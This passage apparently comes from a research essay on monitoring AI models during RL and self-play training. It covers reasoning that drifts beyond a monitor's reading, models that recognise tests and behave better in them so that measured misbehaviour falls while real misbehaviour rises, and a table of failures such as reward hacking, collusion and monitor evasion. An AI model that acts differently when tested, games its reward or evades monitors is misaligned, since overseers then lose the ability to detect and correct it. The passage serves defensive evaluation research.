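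A model's reasoning may not stay readable to a monitor, because a reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't require the reasoning to be in ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* gives an example in which a small model trained on word problems refers to the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog. The words are familiar, but their meanings have changed. Sullivan and Koller also found that training the same model on the same data produced unusual language that differed between runs. A monitor that learned to read one run's reasoning might therefore misread another's.

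Sullivan and Koller's proof that limiting language drift limits reward is less discouraging than it sounds, because its measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people get a sum right 90% of the time and a model gets it right 99% of the time. Counting only the answers, the divergence between them is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) = 0.14.

If the model is wrong once in a million attempts, the divergence is 1.06, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. A model can therefore count as drifting by this measure because it is more accurate than people, even while all its reasoning remains readable.

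Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. But if people usually reason wrongly about a problem and a model reaches the right answer with the same written reasoning, the words must have changed meaning. This is a fair point about problems beyond human ability. The theorem doesn't show how much reward developers would lose in practice by keeping reasoning readable, and the loss may be very small for some tasks. There is some evidence of a loss, since DeepSeek's developers found that penalizing a model for mixing languages made its reasoning easier to read but lowered its performance.

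Developers could watch for strange wording by measuring how hard each checkpoint's reasoning is for a fixed language model to predict. That would miss familiar words with new meanings. They could look for those by giving the reasoning, without the final answer, to a copy of the model from before training. If the copy reaches the same answer less and less often, the reasoning may no longer mean what it appears to mean, or the copy may be too weak to follow it.

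### Tests that a model recognizes

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Suppose it misbehaves in 2% of ordinary cases but recognizes half of the tests and always behaves well in those. The measured rate is then 1%. If training doubles the real rate to 4% and the model learns to recognize 80% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.8%, and a developer would wrongly see an improvement.

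Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. It also lists the possibility that some misalignment appears only in particular contexts and is harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. A frozen set of prompts is unlikely to detect such misalignment unless it includes the right context.

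The evaluation group METR had similar doubts. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, a reassuring result is weaker evidence about the next, more capable model than about the current one.

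The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the monitoring itself. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that the company removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

A more direct way to test monitoring is to plant a known fault and see whether monitoring finds it. For self-play, developers could train a model to have a rare trait, mix its checkpoints with ordinary ones, and ask a separate team to identify the altered checkpoints. If the team missed a trait that appeared in 2% of answers, finding no such trait in a real run would be little reassurance. Success would show only that the team could find faults like the planted one.

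### Signs and blind spots

The table lists the main failures with the measurements that seem most useful for each:

| Failure | Sign | Measurement | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Tactics disappear and return in response to the opponent | Master tournament, with a record of each checkpoint's tactics | Cycles that fall between saved checkpoints |
| Focusing | The model beats current opponents but does worse against others | Cross-tests and separate narrow tests | Weaknesses that independent runs share |
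| Disengagement | One side wins every contest, or every answer in a group earns the same reward | Share of contests or groups that give no learning signal | What other pressures change in the meantime |
| Mediocre stable state | Scores stay steady while outside results stop improving | Fixed outside tests of skill | Whether the players have settled or reached their limit |
| Collusion or reward hacking | Reward rises above true accuracy | Gap between the reward and an outside check | Mistakes in the outside check, and tasks that lack one |
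| Spread of an unrewarded trait | The trait's rate changes between checkpoints | Frozen prompts, blind comparison and the selection term | Very rare traits, and behavior that the model avoids in tests |
| Drift toward reward-seeking | Behavior follows beliefs about the grader over what users want | Copies trained on opposite beliefs about the grader | Changes toward other aims |
| Evasion of a monitor | Alarms become rarer while an independent check still finds faults | A second monitor kept out of training and selection | Blind spots that both monitors share |
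| Language drift | Other models find the reasoning harder to predict or follow | A fixed model that reads every checkpoint's reasoning | Readable reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer |
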